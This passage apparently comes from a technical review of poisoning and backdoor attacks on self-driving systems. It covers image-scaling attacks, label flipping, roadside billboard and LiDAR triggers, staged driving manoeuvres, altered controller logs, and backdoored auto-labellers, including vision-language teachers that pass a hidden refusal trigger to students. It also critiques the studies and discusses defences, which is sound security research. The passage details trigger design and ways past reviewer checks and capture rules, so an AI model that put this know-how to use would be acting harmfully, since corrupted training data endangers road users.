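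These attacks need far fewer images than BadDet's, but the attacker has to supply the image file itself and know both the scaling function and the size of the model's input. Public models use only a few of each. Most of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues checked used one of two kinds of scaling, and *TransCAB* suggests preparing 60 images instead of 20 to cover the three usual input sizes of YOLOv4. A developer that uses its own settings would be harder to target.

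The defence also takes little work. In the *TransCAB* experiments, shrinking each image to a random intermediate size and then to the final size destroyed the hidden picture. A developer could also have reviewers look at images after scaling, when the cones or the shirt are visible. Han and colleagues expect that few developers do this, because the software usually scales images during training and does not save the results. A developer that keeps its own originals and takes only labels from the vendor avoids the problem altogether.

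### Changing labels alone

A vendor that cannot alter images can still falsify labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested this on sound recordings, so the results do not transfer directly to cameras or LiDAR. The data were about 9,600 clips of single vehicles recorded at junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck clips to "car" and trained a small neural network to classify vehicles by sound.

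The attacker in this scenario can write to a file in the training pipeline that has no cryptographic signature, such as the annotation spreadsheet. Dahme lists a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers. A signature would reveal edits made after the vendor delivers the spreadsheet, but not false labels that the vendor's own staff entered before signing it.

After the change, the network classified 95.7% of unaltered truck recordings as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The attack causes a permanent failure on one class and needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as this report uses the term. Dahme also tried adding a trigger, a white square on the image of the sound's frequencies, but the network misclassified 94.9% of trucks both with and without it.

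Overall accuracy hides such a failure because trucks are only a small share β of the test clips, here about 2.7%. If only truck accuracy changes, even a fall from 100% to zero lowers overall accuracy by no more than β, or about 2.7 percentage points. Dahme presents this limit as true of any model, but it holds only if accuracy on the other classes does not fall too. Checking the accuracy of each class separately would expose the failure.

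The size of the effect is harder to explain. The 48 clips are 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck clips used for training. A network that could not tell the relabelled trucks from the others would do best to give every truck a 26% probability of "car" and 74% of "truck", so it would still answer "truck". Dahme's explanation is that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. Deleting the 48 clips instead of relabelling them would help test this. The paper also reports a run with 192 relabelled truck clips, more than the 182 reportedly available, so at least one of its counts is wrong. The 95.7% figure should be treated with caution until someone repeats the experiment.

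Two earlier studies planted true backdoors by changing labels alone. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used models that list every kind of object in a picture. The trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a bus, a bicycle and a traffic light in the same image. The attacker finds the training images that already contain this combination and falsifies their labels. The paper reported a success rate of up to 98%. Street scenes offer an attacker many such combinations, but a common one would also activate the backdoor by accident.

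*Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that a label-only backdoor does not always need a trigger already in the training images. Its method, FLIP, first trains models on conventionally poisoned images and records how the weights change. It then searches for false labels that would push the weights in the same direction when the images are clean. With 2% of the labels changed in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points. The attacker does need the images to calculate which labels to change, and a vendor has them for its own batches. Both studies concern models that classify whole images, so it is unclear whether the same methods would work on the boxes in a driving dataset.

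### Would a reviewer catch it?

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited the training data themselves. They assumed an attacker could do the same and did not measure how hard that would be. None of them submitted a tampered batch through a real vendor's quality checks, so the success rates apply only to poisoned data that has already reached the training set.

Researchers disagree about whether tampered data would get that far. Han and colleagues argue that developers commonly use outside annotation services and that a malicious one could "easily" poison a dataset. They cite a market report on driving-data annotation and a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. These sources support the claims that developers outsource labelling and that a government agency takes backdoors seriously, but not that poisoning is easy.

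In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) call it implausible that an attacker could edit labels at all. They argue that reviewers check labels from a crowd or an outside company for mismatches with the scene, and that a company labeling its own data controls it so tightly that an attacker has "no natural entry point". Their own attack changes the scene that the LiDAR records, not the labels, so their account of what is realistic, like those in the other papers, suits the attack they propose.

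Han and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, accept that a person who opens a file with an obviously wrong label will probably notice the problem. The two sides disagree about whether anyone opens the file. Han and colleagues assume the dataset is too large for manual inspection, while Parsons and Li assume that honest reviewers check the poisoned examples.

The second assumption is weakest for in-house labelling. Tesla's job advertisements suggest that its labellers are mostly employees, and an employee who draws labels already has the access needed to tamper with them. Tight control may make a malicious employee easier to catch, but it does not remove that access.

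If 20 of the 3,626 lane images are poisoned and a developer rechecks a random 1% of the full set, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is about 18%. Rechecking 5% raises the chance to about 64%. With 100 poisoned images, a 1% check would find at least one about 63% of the time. A light check will therefore fairly often miss an attack that needs only a few poisoned images, but it will almost certainly detect one that needs to poison 10% to 30% of the images, as BadDet does.

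A reviewer can also find a bad label without recognizing it as part of an attack. A lane line that swerves into the next lane for no reason should raise suspicion, but a missing box around a parked car with luggage on its roof looks like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who only redraws that box would leave the other poisoned frames in place.

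## Experiments that poison fleet footage through the road scene

An attacker with no access to a developer's files can still alter the road scenes that the developer's cars record. The footage is genuine, and labeling it correctly may not stop the attack. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on a traffic-light classifier in CARLA, a driving simulator.

### Billboards that match the lights

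The classifier takes an image from the car's camera and outputs red, yellow or green. Patel and colleagues first trained it in a simulated town with 24 traffic lights, where it was 99.57% accurate. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was 65.51%, which gives a developer a reason to retrain it there.

The attacker puts electronic billboards beside some of the second town's traffic lights. During retraining (the "bait" stage), a billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. Once the retrained cars are in service, the attacker switches the pictures, so the cat appears with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow. The lights work normally throughout, and the labellers record their true colours.

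The retraining set had 12,400 images of each colour, all taken within 35 metres of a light. After retraining without the attack, the classifier reached 98.25% accuracy on test images that included billboards, so the billboards alone caused few errors. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after the attack and the switch.

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Share of the 37 lights | Accuracy, billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, billboards at different lights |
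|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | Not applicable |

Moving the billboards by a few metres made little difference, and other sets of pictures worked about as well. Retraining only the last layers, which hold about 21% of the weights, weakened the attack but did not prevent it. With 18 lights affected, accuracy at those lights was 74% instead of 62%.

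The attack works because, at a light with a billboard, the picture predicts the label as well as the lamp does, so the training loss doesn't favour the lamp. A model can fit all the training images by using the picture where there is one and the lamp everywhere else. A model that already predicts the label from the object usually hinders clean-label poisoning, but this classifier was wrong on about a third of the second town's images when retraining began, and using the pictures was an easy way to reduce those errors.

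Even with billboards at all 37 lights, the classifier did not rely on the billboard pictures alone. If it had, its accuracy after the switch would have been zero instead of 33.89%. Patel and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not which colours the model confused. With the pictures they used, a model that followed the billboards would classify a red light as yellow, not green. Because the billboards are electronic, an attacker could change the order of the pictures to cause a more dangerous error.

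Testing on held-out images from the bait stage would not reveal the problem, because the billboard pictures still match the lights. Testing at lights without billboards might reveal it, but Patel and colleagues do not report how the poisoned classifiers performed there.

The simulation also leaves out much of what a developer does. The retraining images all came from one town, where three lights are 8% of the total. In a training set from many cities, the same three lights would be a tiny share. The classifier received the whole camera image, whereas a system that first locates the lamp and crops the image around it would remove most of the billboard. The simulator supplied the true colour of each light, so no labeller could notice that a dog appeared with every green. On a real street, the attacker would have to keep the billboard's pictures synchronised with the lights for as long as cars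 were collecting data.

### Extra LiDAR points on cars

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li aim for an attack that needs only an object placed where a data-collection car will pass. The object adds a dense cluster of LiDAR points to a few cars in the training data, and all the labels stay correct. The detector should learn to associate the cluster with cars and later classify a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the same object as a car.

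To design the cluster, Parsons and Li started with 250 random points in a sphere of one-metre radius. They trained a substitute detector on public driving data and repeatedly moved the points so that the detector would report a car at the cluster's centre. Before adding the cluster to a frame, they made four slightly shifted copies of each point, for a total of 1,000. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 training frames from KITTI (0.5%), with one car in each. Then they fine-tuned a published version of PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, that had been trained on clean KITTI data.

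Parsons and Li tested the detector on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists with the cluster added. In 73% of cases, the detector missed the person and reported a car within three metres of the cluster (83% for cyclists, 63% for pedestrians). In a control experiment that used a random cluster of the same size in both training and testing, the overall rate was 42%, so the careful arrangement of the points added 31 percentage points. The detector missed the person about equally often with the designed cluster (99%) and the random one (100%).

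Neither figure measures how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. That would require adding the cluster to pedestrians and testing a detector trained without poison, and Parsons and Li report no such test. They designed the points to look like a car to one detector, so the points might also fool another that was not trained on them. A thousand extra points could also obscure the few that a pedestrian normally returns. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 12% of frames raised misclassification only from 73% to 83%, which could mean that a few poisoned frames are enough or that much of the effect does not depend on poisoning.

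The results on a second detector, SECOND, were weaker even with 10% of frames poisoned. The designed cluster caused misclassification in 47.5% of cases and the random one in 56.5%. These figures count any car reported with a confidence of at least 0.1. When Parsons and Li raised that threshold to 0.5, the designed cluster had the higher rate, 25.5% compared with 8% for the random one. All of these results come from one training run per model.

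The poisoned PointPillars also lost 6.1 points of average precision on clean frames, and the control, fine-tuned with random points, lost 7.7. Parsons and Li therefore attribute the loss to the extra fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data alone would have tested this explanation directly. A developer who compared the new model with the old one would see the drop, whatever its cause.

Nobody has built the object. Parsons and Li added the points to data files, and they describe a possible physical version with chrome reflectors on thin struts that are coated to absorb the LiDAR's light. A cyclist could carry it on a rear rack. But the device they illustrate is about 40 centimetres across, while the sphere that produced the 73% result is two metres across. In their tests, misclassification stayed low for spheres 1.8 metres across or smaller. A physical object could also change the labels, because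 an annotator might draw a larger box around a car with a large object attached. The experiment used boxes that annotators had drawn before the points were added.

*Mirage* is therefore closer to a test of tampered files with correct labels than of the road-scene channel. Parsons and Li formally describe an attacker who can insert poisoned samples into the dataset, but their conclusion describes one who can only place an object in public.

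### Traffic patterns as a trigger

The trigger can also be a way of driving. In *IMPOSITION*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) attacked trajectory prediction models, which used two seconds of nearby vehicles' movement to predict the next six. The trigger was a combination of movements by several vehicles, such as cars copying the self-driving car's own movements. A backdoored model might then predict that the car ahead will brake sharply, and the self-driving car could brake hard for no reason.

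The paper's abstract describes a trigger taken from the training data, with no direct poisoning, but in the method the researchers add the paths of invented vehicles to recorded clips, and the attacker distributes the altered dataset. They poisoned 5% of the training samples from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and counted an attack as successful if the prediction error grew by more than a metre. Simple hand-designed patterns succeeded in 60% to 67% of cases.

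A second version chose the added paths by optimisation and succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases. It minimises

$$A = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}} \rVert}$$

where the first gradient is the weight change that ordinary training on the poisoned clip would call for, and the second is the change that would produce the attacker's false prediction. A is zero when the two point in the same direction. Training on the poisoned clips then moves the model towards the false prediction even though the recorded future paths in those clips are normal. The researchers also restricted the added vehicles to movements that a real car could make.

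In the most successful case, the average error in the final predicted position rose from 4.1 to 7.4 metres. The hand-designed patterns also made between 21% and 27% of ordinary predictions worse by more than half a metre, which a developer would probably notice. The optimised patterns affected only 7% to 16% of ordinary predictions.

Nobody drove these patterns on a road. In principle a group of drivers could, and the cars' recorded motion would supply the labels without an annotator. But the drivers would have to perform the pattern precisely, in view of a recording car, and often enough to affect the model, which at the experiment's rate means one training sample in 20.

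### Altered driving logs

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poisoned the unlabelled driving logs that engineers use to tune cruise control and lane keeping (*BADControl*, USENIX Security 2026). Their attacker compromises either the data loggers in test vehicles or an outside supplier of driving data. This requires more access than a passer-by has, but the trigger is the only part of the attack that has to appear on the road.

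The controllers they attacked are simple formulas, not neural networks. One standard type calculates its output u, such as an acceleration, from the error e, such as the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead:

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i T_s \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

T_s is the time between measurements, and the three K values set how strongly the controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Engineers can calculate the K values from logs of past driving, so someone who alters the logs can change these values.

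Burbano and colleagues changed the logged values so that the tuned controller would amplify an oscillation at one frequency as much as possible. They kept each change small and required the controller to remain stable, since engineers would reject an unstable one. In one lane-keeping test, they altered 10% of the logged values, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the log. This raised the greatest amplification at any frequency from 1 to about 2.5.

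An attacker activates the backdoor in cruise control by driving ahead of two other cars and repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. The middle car follows normally, so its speed rises and falls too. The last car, which has the backdoored controller, overreacts and hits the middle car. In one example, the attacker completed a cycle about every 11 seconds.

In CARLA, when the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the last car crashed in 33% of tests with one type of controller and 78% with another. With harder acceleration and braking, between 3.5 and 5 m/s², it crashed every time. Cars with normal controllers never crashed. For lane keeping, the trigger was a series of patches on the road, and the backdoored cars crossed the lane line by 62% and 43% of their own width. The researchers set the strength of this attack so that a car with a normal controller would just reach the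 line.

They also tested two small robots in a laboratory, one following the other. The backdoored robot hit the one in front in half of the tests with the mildest manoeuvre and in every test with stronger ones. A program that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres found only one crash in 30 runs on one controller and none in 30 on the other. It always chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision at that moment, but this attack sometimes requires the gap to grow first.

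A controller with few parameters is easier to inspect than a neural network because engineers can calculate how strongly it amplifies each frequency and look for an unexpected peak. Penalising large parameter values during tuning reduced the peak in all but one of the four controllers, a cruise controller. Burbano and colleagues therefore developed a tuning method that limits amplification even if the log contains errors up to a chosen size. Their attack applies only where engineers calculate the settings from logs rather than tuning the controller by hand.

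### Getting past the capture rules

None of these four studies includes the step at which a fleet decides what to keep. Patel and colleagues trained on the images recorded near each light, and Parsons and Li simply poisoned the first 16 frames of their training set. In a customer fleet, a poisoned clip has to match a capture rule on the car and then survive sampling on the server. If a share r of all recorded clips is poisoned, the poisoned share of the training set is approximately

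$$r_{\text{train}} \approx r \cdot \frac{q_{\text{poison}}}{q}$$

where q is the chance that an average clip enters the training set and q_poison is the chance for a poisoned one. Selection helps the attacker if the ratio is above 1 and hinders the attacker if it is below 1.

Suppose the fleet uploads one ordinary clip in 10,000. An object left beside the road would have to appear in 10,000 clips for the server to receive about one. If the attacker stages 100 sudden stops in front of fleet cars, and a rule for hard braking catches half of them, the server receives 50 clips. A rule that favours rare events can admit far more poison per attempt, provided the attacker can cause the event. The staged clips also join a small collection. If they make the current model fail, engineers may ask the fleet for similar clips, which gives the attacker another chance.

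But engineers are also more likely to watch a clip of a rare event, such as a near miss, than one of an empty road, and 50 similar near misses on the same street would look odd. Removing near-duplicates or limiting how much footage one vehicle or place can contribute would discard most of them. The attacker does not know the rules for selecting footage and cannot easily tell whether a clip was uploaded. The trigger must also be visible in the same clip as the event, and each attempt takes time and risks a real crash.

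No published experiment appears to have modelled a driving fleet's capture rules. The closest evidence comes from active learning, in which software chooses which examples people label next. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, considered an outsider who must get malicious images selected for retraining and mislead the people who label them. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested the selection step with correctly labelled images, using small standard image collections instead of driving data.

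In their experiments, the software selected 10% of a pool of new images over ten rounds. One method chose the images with the highest entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and low when it is confident. The attacker had a copy of the current model, started with images it was unsure about, and altered them to make it less sure still while keeping the trigger in place.

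With 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pool poisoned, random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images, as expected since it takes a tenth of the pool. Entropy selection picked 29% of them before the extra alteration and 89% after it. By the formula above, poisoned images then made up about 4.5% of the selection, nine times their share of the pool. The final attack success rate was 44%, compared with 16% under random selection.

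The same method can also filter out poison. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and with a different trigger, entropy selection picked only 2% of the poisoned images without the extra alteration, while random selection picked 13%. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poisoned images using a different model from the one doing the selection, the results fell to about the level of random selection. An outsider who cannot copy a carmaker's current model would probably face the same problem, at least with rules based on the model's uncertainty. A rule for hard braking is easier to guess, and an attacker can satisfy it without the model.

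Poisoned examples that pass selection can also multiply through data augmentation, in which software generates new training examples from existing ones. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker whose altered point clouds are augmented this way. Augmentation increases the number of poisoned examples, but it raises the poisoning rate only if the software makes more copies of each poisoned example, on average, than of each clean one.

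Capture rules would affect the attacks in this section differently. A traffic light with a billboard beside it is an ordinary scene, so most customer cars would not upload it. The *Mirage* cluster might be even less likely to pass a rule based on uncertainty, because Parsons and Li designed it to make a detector confident that it sees a car. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues wanted their traffic patterns to be rare so that normal driving would not activate the backdoor, and that rarity could help the patterns match a rule for unusual behaviour. Rules that favour rare events therefore seem likely to block attackers who only leave objects by the road, but create an opportunity for those who can stage events.

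That protection is weaker when a developer deliberately collects ordinary footage, as Waymo does with manual drives in a new city. The developer wants footage of normal junctions and traffic lights, and has little earlier footage of the same streets to compare it with. *Bait and Switch* simulates this situation.

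## Experiments on automatic labelling

Footage that passes the capture rules still needs labels, and software now produces many of them. An attacker could cause false labels by manipulating the footage that the labelling model processes or by putting a backdoor in the model itself. Trajectory prediction usually needs no labelling model for its targets, because the cars' recorded movements serve as the labels. In principle, an attacker could therefore create misleading training examples just by driving.

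No published experiment appears to have attacked a complete offboard labeller for driving data. The evidence comes from image classifiers, general-purpose detectors and trajectory predictors, so conclusions about driving labellers are partly inferred.

### How an offboard labeller works

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) described a labeller that Waymo researchers built for LiDAR clips. Its first stage is a detector that combines several consecutive sweeps, corrected for the car's movement. The labeller runs the detector on copies of the scene rotated to ten angles and merges the results, which would take too long in a moving car. Each detected object gets a box, a class and a confidence score.

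A tracker then links boxes from different frames that seem to belong to the same object. It uses a standard Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. For each tracked object, the software collects the LiDAR points in and just around its boxes. When the car passes a parked van, for example, it scans the van from behind, alongside and in front, so the collected points cover more of the van's sides than any single frame does.

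Next, a simple classifier separates stationary objects from moving ones. It is over 99% accurate for vehicles because the whole path is available. For a stationary object, the software merges the points from all frames, starts from the box with the highest detector score, predicts one refined box and copies it to every frame. For a moving object, a network refines the box in each frame using the points and boxes from a window of frames centred on it. Finally, the system exports a box, a class and an identity number for each object in each frame.

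On a selection of test clips from Waymo's public dataset, Qi and colleagues found these labels as good as human ones or slightly better. But the published refinement steps adjust only a box's position, size and orientation, not its class. If the detector classifies a pedestrian as a car, these steps may make the box more accurate but leave the label wrong.

Newer automatic labellers can start from models that someone else trained. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) used existing vision-language models to label images, then trained small detectors on those labels without any human labels. The detectors remained competitive on several datasets at much lower labelling cost. The study covers object detection in general rather than a driving company's pipeline, but a developer who labels data this way also has to trust the supplier of the labelling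 model.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

The Waymo pseudo-labelling study described earlier shows how much training data one labelling model can influence. Caine and colleagues trained a teacher model on 79 human-labelled drives, then trained a student on those drives plus 1,279 others that only the teacher had labelled. About 94% of the student's drives therefore had no human labels.

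The teacher's labels improved the student's accuracy even in Kirkland, where the researchers used no human labels. The student's average precision was 37.2 for vehicles and 27.1 for pedestrians, compared with 26.1 and 14.5 for a model trained on the human labels alone. More accurate teachers generally produced more accurate students, and a large, slow teacher could improve a small, fast student. Because the student learned so much from the teacher's correct labels, it could presumably learn from consistent false labels too.

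The only filter on these labels was the teacher's confidence threshold, usually 0.5. This filter keeps confident mistakes and discards correct boxes with low scores. An object whose box is discarded can then become an example of background, just as if someone had deleted its box. An attacker could therefore remove a pedestrian's box by lowering the teacher's confidence from 0.6 to 0.4, without making the teacher misclassify the pedestrian.

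### Poisoned footage and an honest labeller

Most experiments on poisoning unlabelled data use semi-supervised learning, in which most images start without labels and the model labels them itself as it trains. In common methods, an image u receives the pseudo-label

$$\hat{y}(u) = \arg\max_k\, p_k(u), \quad \text{if } \max_k\, p_k(u) \ge \tau$$

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and τ is a confidence threshold, 0.95 in one well-known method. Below the threshold, the image has no effect on that training step.

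Automatic labelling defeats the simplest backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a yellow square to unlabelled pictures of stop signs, hoping the model will learn to classify signs with the square as speed limits. A reasonably good model labels the pictures "stop", and further training associates the square with stop signs. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) points out that the attacker controls only the image, while the model sets the label and may change it during training.

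Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, tested five existing backdoor attacks in this setting and reported that all of them failed. One had a success rate of 0% despite using 20 times as much poison as their own method. (In a later paper, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, credit two earlier attacks with up to 33% and 37.5% when the attacker does not know the labelled data.)

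Shejwalkar and colleagues solved the problem with a form of clean-label poisoning in which the labeller makes no mistakes. They added the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The model learns to label those images correctly, and as training continues it relies increasingly on the trigger, which is simpler than the object.

The attack poisoned 0.2% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 of 50,000 training images. It succeeded on more than 80% of marked test images in most of the 20 combinations of training method and dataset. The attacker did not need to know the labelled images or the model's design.

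These training methods also distort images heavily and blank out parts of them, so choosing the right class was not enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that the trigger must be a repeating pattern that covers the whole image. Connor and Emanuele's results suggest that this is too strict. Their trigger occupied only the four corners, and their average success rate reached 96.9%, although their main tests poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. They also found that blending or distorting the images too strongly scattered the model's labels over many classes, which would leave the model with no single class to associate with the trigger.

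Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, did make the model produce false labels. His attack changes the classification of one chosen image, so it is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor. Adding only that image to the unlabelled data fails, because the model gives it the correct label. The attacker therefore takes a labelled image x′ of the desired class and adds a series of blends between it and the chosen image x*:

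$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^{*}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The blend at α = 0 is the labelled image, so the model soon labels it with confidence. The next blend looks almost the same and receives the same label, and training on that label makes the model confident about the blend after it. The false label spreads along the chain until it reaches x*. Carlini got the best results by packing the blends more densely near the labelled end. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough for the attack to succeed, and more accurate training methods were easier to attack.

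The chain would be difficult to use against an offboard labeller. Cameras do not record half-transparent blends of two scenes, so the attacker would have to alter files. A labeller trained beforehand also labels each clip only once, so a false label cannot spread along the chain. The label might still advance one step per round if each student became the next teacher.

The attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues does not depend on labels changing, and a fully trained labeller would give the marked images their correct class immediately. Its trigger is a repeating grid over the entire image, which no roadside object produces. A physical version would therefore need a trigger attached to real cars or signs, as in the staged scenes of the previous section.

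That difference also limits the best defensive result. Lee and colleagues converted each unlabelled image into a sum of coarse and fine patterns, altered the fine ones, and converted it back before training. This cut the success rate of the grid attack from 99.78% to zero with a slight loss of accuracy. A bag on a car roof or a fallen traffic cone consists largely of coarse shapes, so altering the fine patterns would probably not remove it.

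### A backdoor in the labelling model

An attacker who supplies or adapts the labelling model can choose which objects it mislabels. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked detectors that find whatever objects a user names in text, such as "ambulance" or "cyclist". In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to adapt a public detector to the customer's few hundred labelled images. The company leaves the detector's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, for the image and text parts of the network, along with a small network that adjusts the text prompts to each image.

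The dishonest company also designs the trigger, a small patch, while training the detector. It minimises two losses together, one for correct detections on clean images and one for the attacker's chosen output on images with the patch. The patch starts large and gradually shrinks during training. Raj and Arora report high success rates both for changing an object's class and for making it disappear. The adapted detector also outperformed the unadapted public version on clean images, so a customer who compared the two would have reason to accept it.

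The experiments tested the attack on the detector as a finished product, not as a labeller of training data. If a developer used the detector to label footage, the backdoor would affect only frames containing the patch, so the attacker would still need the patch to appear in the recordings. For example, if 200 frames contained a pedestrian marked with the patch and the detector dropped the pedestrian's box in 90% of them, the student model's training set would contain 180 poisoned frames. An audit for tampering would find nothing, because nobody would have altered the label files.

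Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, tested whether such a fault passes from teacher to student in vision-language models that caption images and answer questions about them. They trained each teacher to refuse to answer when an image contained a faint textured patch, then used it to train a clean student. The student generated its own answers, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Some of the student's training images contained the patch, but no one supplied a refusal as the correct answer.

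The table gives results for image captioning. The sizes are in billions of parameters, and success means that the student refused to answer.

| Model family | Teacher and student size | Highest tested share of marked images with 0% success | Success at a higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 and 7 | 5% | 99.1% at 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 and 7 | 10% | 99.4% at 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 7 | 5% | 99.7% at 10% |
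| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 3 | 7.5% | 98.6% at 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 and 8 | 0% | 97.5% at 5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 and 2 | 2.5% | 85.0% at 7.5% |

The change was abrupt. For the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, marking 7.5% of images gave an average success rate of 66.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.6 points. These figures are consistent with the backdoor forming almost completely in two runs and not at all in the third. A developer who tested only one student could easily misjudge the teacher.

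A driving company whose roads contain few marked objects could still be at risk despite these thresholds. Fu and colleagues write that backdoors spread more gradually when a student learns from fixed answers the teacher produced in advance, which is closer to pseudo-labelling. They also passed on a backdoor with no marked images in the student's data, by using a texture over the whole image and raising the teacher's probability of refusing while its visible answers stayed normal. An exported box and class do not include those probabilities. The developer can also inspect fixed labels and remove the false ones before training.

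### Would tracking or a second sensor correct the label?

In a hypothetical 20-second clip at ten frames a second, a labeller tracks one pedestrian through all 200 frames. A patch on her coat makes the detector classify her as a traffic cone whenever the patch is visible. The steps published by Qi and colleagues leave open how a labeller should resolve conflicting classes within a track, but two simple rules show what could happen.

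If the labeller gives the whole track its most common class, a patch that is visible in 60 frames does no harm, because the other 140 frames are classified correctly. If the patch is visible in 120 frames, all 200 receive the false class, including the 80 where the patch is not visible. If the labeller uses the class with the highest confidence, a single frame could decide the label for the whole track. This rule would make a backdoor designed to produce confident errors more effective.

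Spreading a false label also has drawbacks for the attacker. The 80 frames without a visible patch train the student to label some ordinary pedestrians as cones, which weakens the link between the trigger and the false label and may lower accuracy on clean images. The 200 frames are also nearly identical, so they amount to one poisoned scene despite their number.

Similarly, if the detector misses a parked car in a few frames, a box estimated from the other frames can fill the gap. But if the trigger hides the car in every frame, there is no track for the refinement networks to refine. Tracking therefore corrects brief errors better than persistent ones, which favours an attacker who attaches the trigger to the object over one who leaves it beside the road.

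A second sensor helps catch labelling errors if its model makes different mistakes. A printed patch that hides a pedestrian from a camera model leaves the pedestrian's shape in the LiDAR points, so a separate LiDAR detector could still find them. LiDAR can't check the colour of a traffic light, however. Both sensors can detect a solid object such as a roof bag, so an attacker with access to both models could use it as a trigger in each. A labeller that feeds both sensors into one network doesn't produce two independent labels to compare.

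How the pipeline handles a disagreement matters as much as detecting it. Sending the clip to a person could correct the label. Dropping the disputed box but still training on the whole frame would teach the model to treat the pedestrian as background, which is what the attacker wants. The safer automatic choice is to exclude that part of the frame from the training loss, although this also discards some difficult but untampered examples.

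### Labels from recorded motion

A trajectory predictor's labels are records of what the vehicles did next, so someone who stages a manoeuvre in front of a recording car supplies both the input and the label, and both accurately record what happened.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) tested which manoeuvres would make good triggers. The researchers edited nuScenes data files and trained a predictor called Autobot. In the poisoned examples, one vehicle performed the trigger, and the researchers replaced the future path of another vehicle, the target, with hard braking or a right turn.

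When the trigger was just a vehicle 25 metres ahead of the target or behind it, the model could not learn the association well from 10% poisoned examples, because ordinary cars often occupy the same positions. Braking at a random position was also hard to learn. A second vehicle that copied another's movements worked very well, but an attacker would have to coordinate two cars. Messaoud and colleagues therefore focused on a vehicle that brakes at a set position relative to the target, which one driver could do. This trigger worked even when the vehicle was behind the target, where it should have little influence on what the target does next.

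With 5% of examples poisoned and braking as the attacker's chosen response, the trigger raised the average distance between the predicted and true paths from 3.5 to 6.7 metres, and the distance at the end of the prediction from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. When the chosen response was a right turn, the average distance rose only from 3.5 to 4.6 metres. Errors on ordinary traffic increased by less than a metre in both cases.

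Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) tried to make false paths look correct in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, a revised and retitled version of *IMPOSITION*. They altered the past movement of the vehicle nearest the self-driving car and gave that vehicle a harmful future path, such as a turn towards the car. Then they bent the lanes in the accompanying map so that the path seemed to follow the road.

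With 5% of examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in 74% to 91% of cases across six predictors, judged by average error. An attack again counted as successful if the poisoned model's error was over a metre larger than a clean model's on the same altered scene, which excludes errors that the strange movement would have caused anyway. One predictor, HiVT, had an average error of 0.75 metres in ordinary scenes and 3.67 metres with the trigger. Capping the size of weight changes during training and adding noise to them lowered the success rate on HiVT only from 91.1% to 88.5%.

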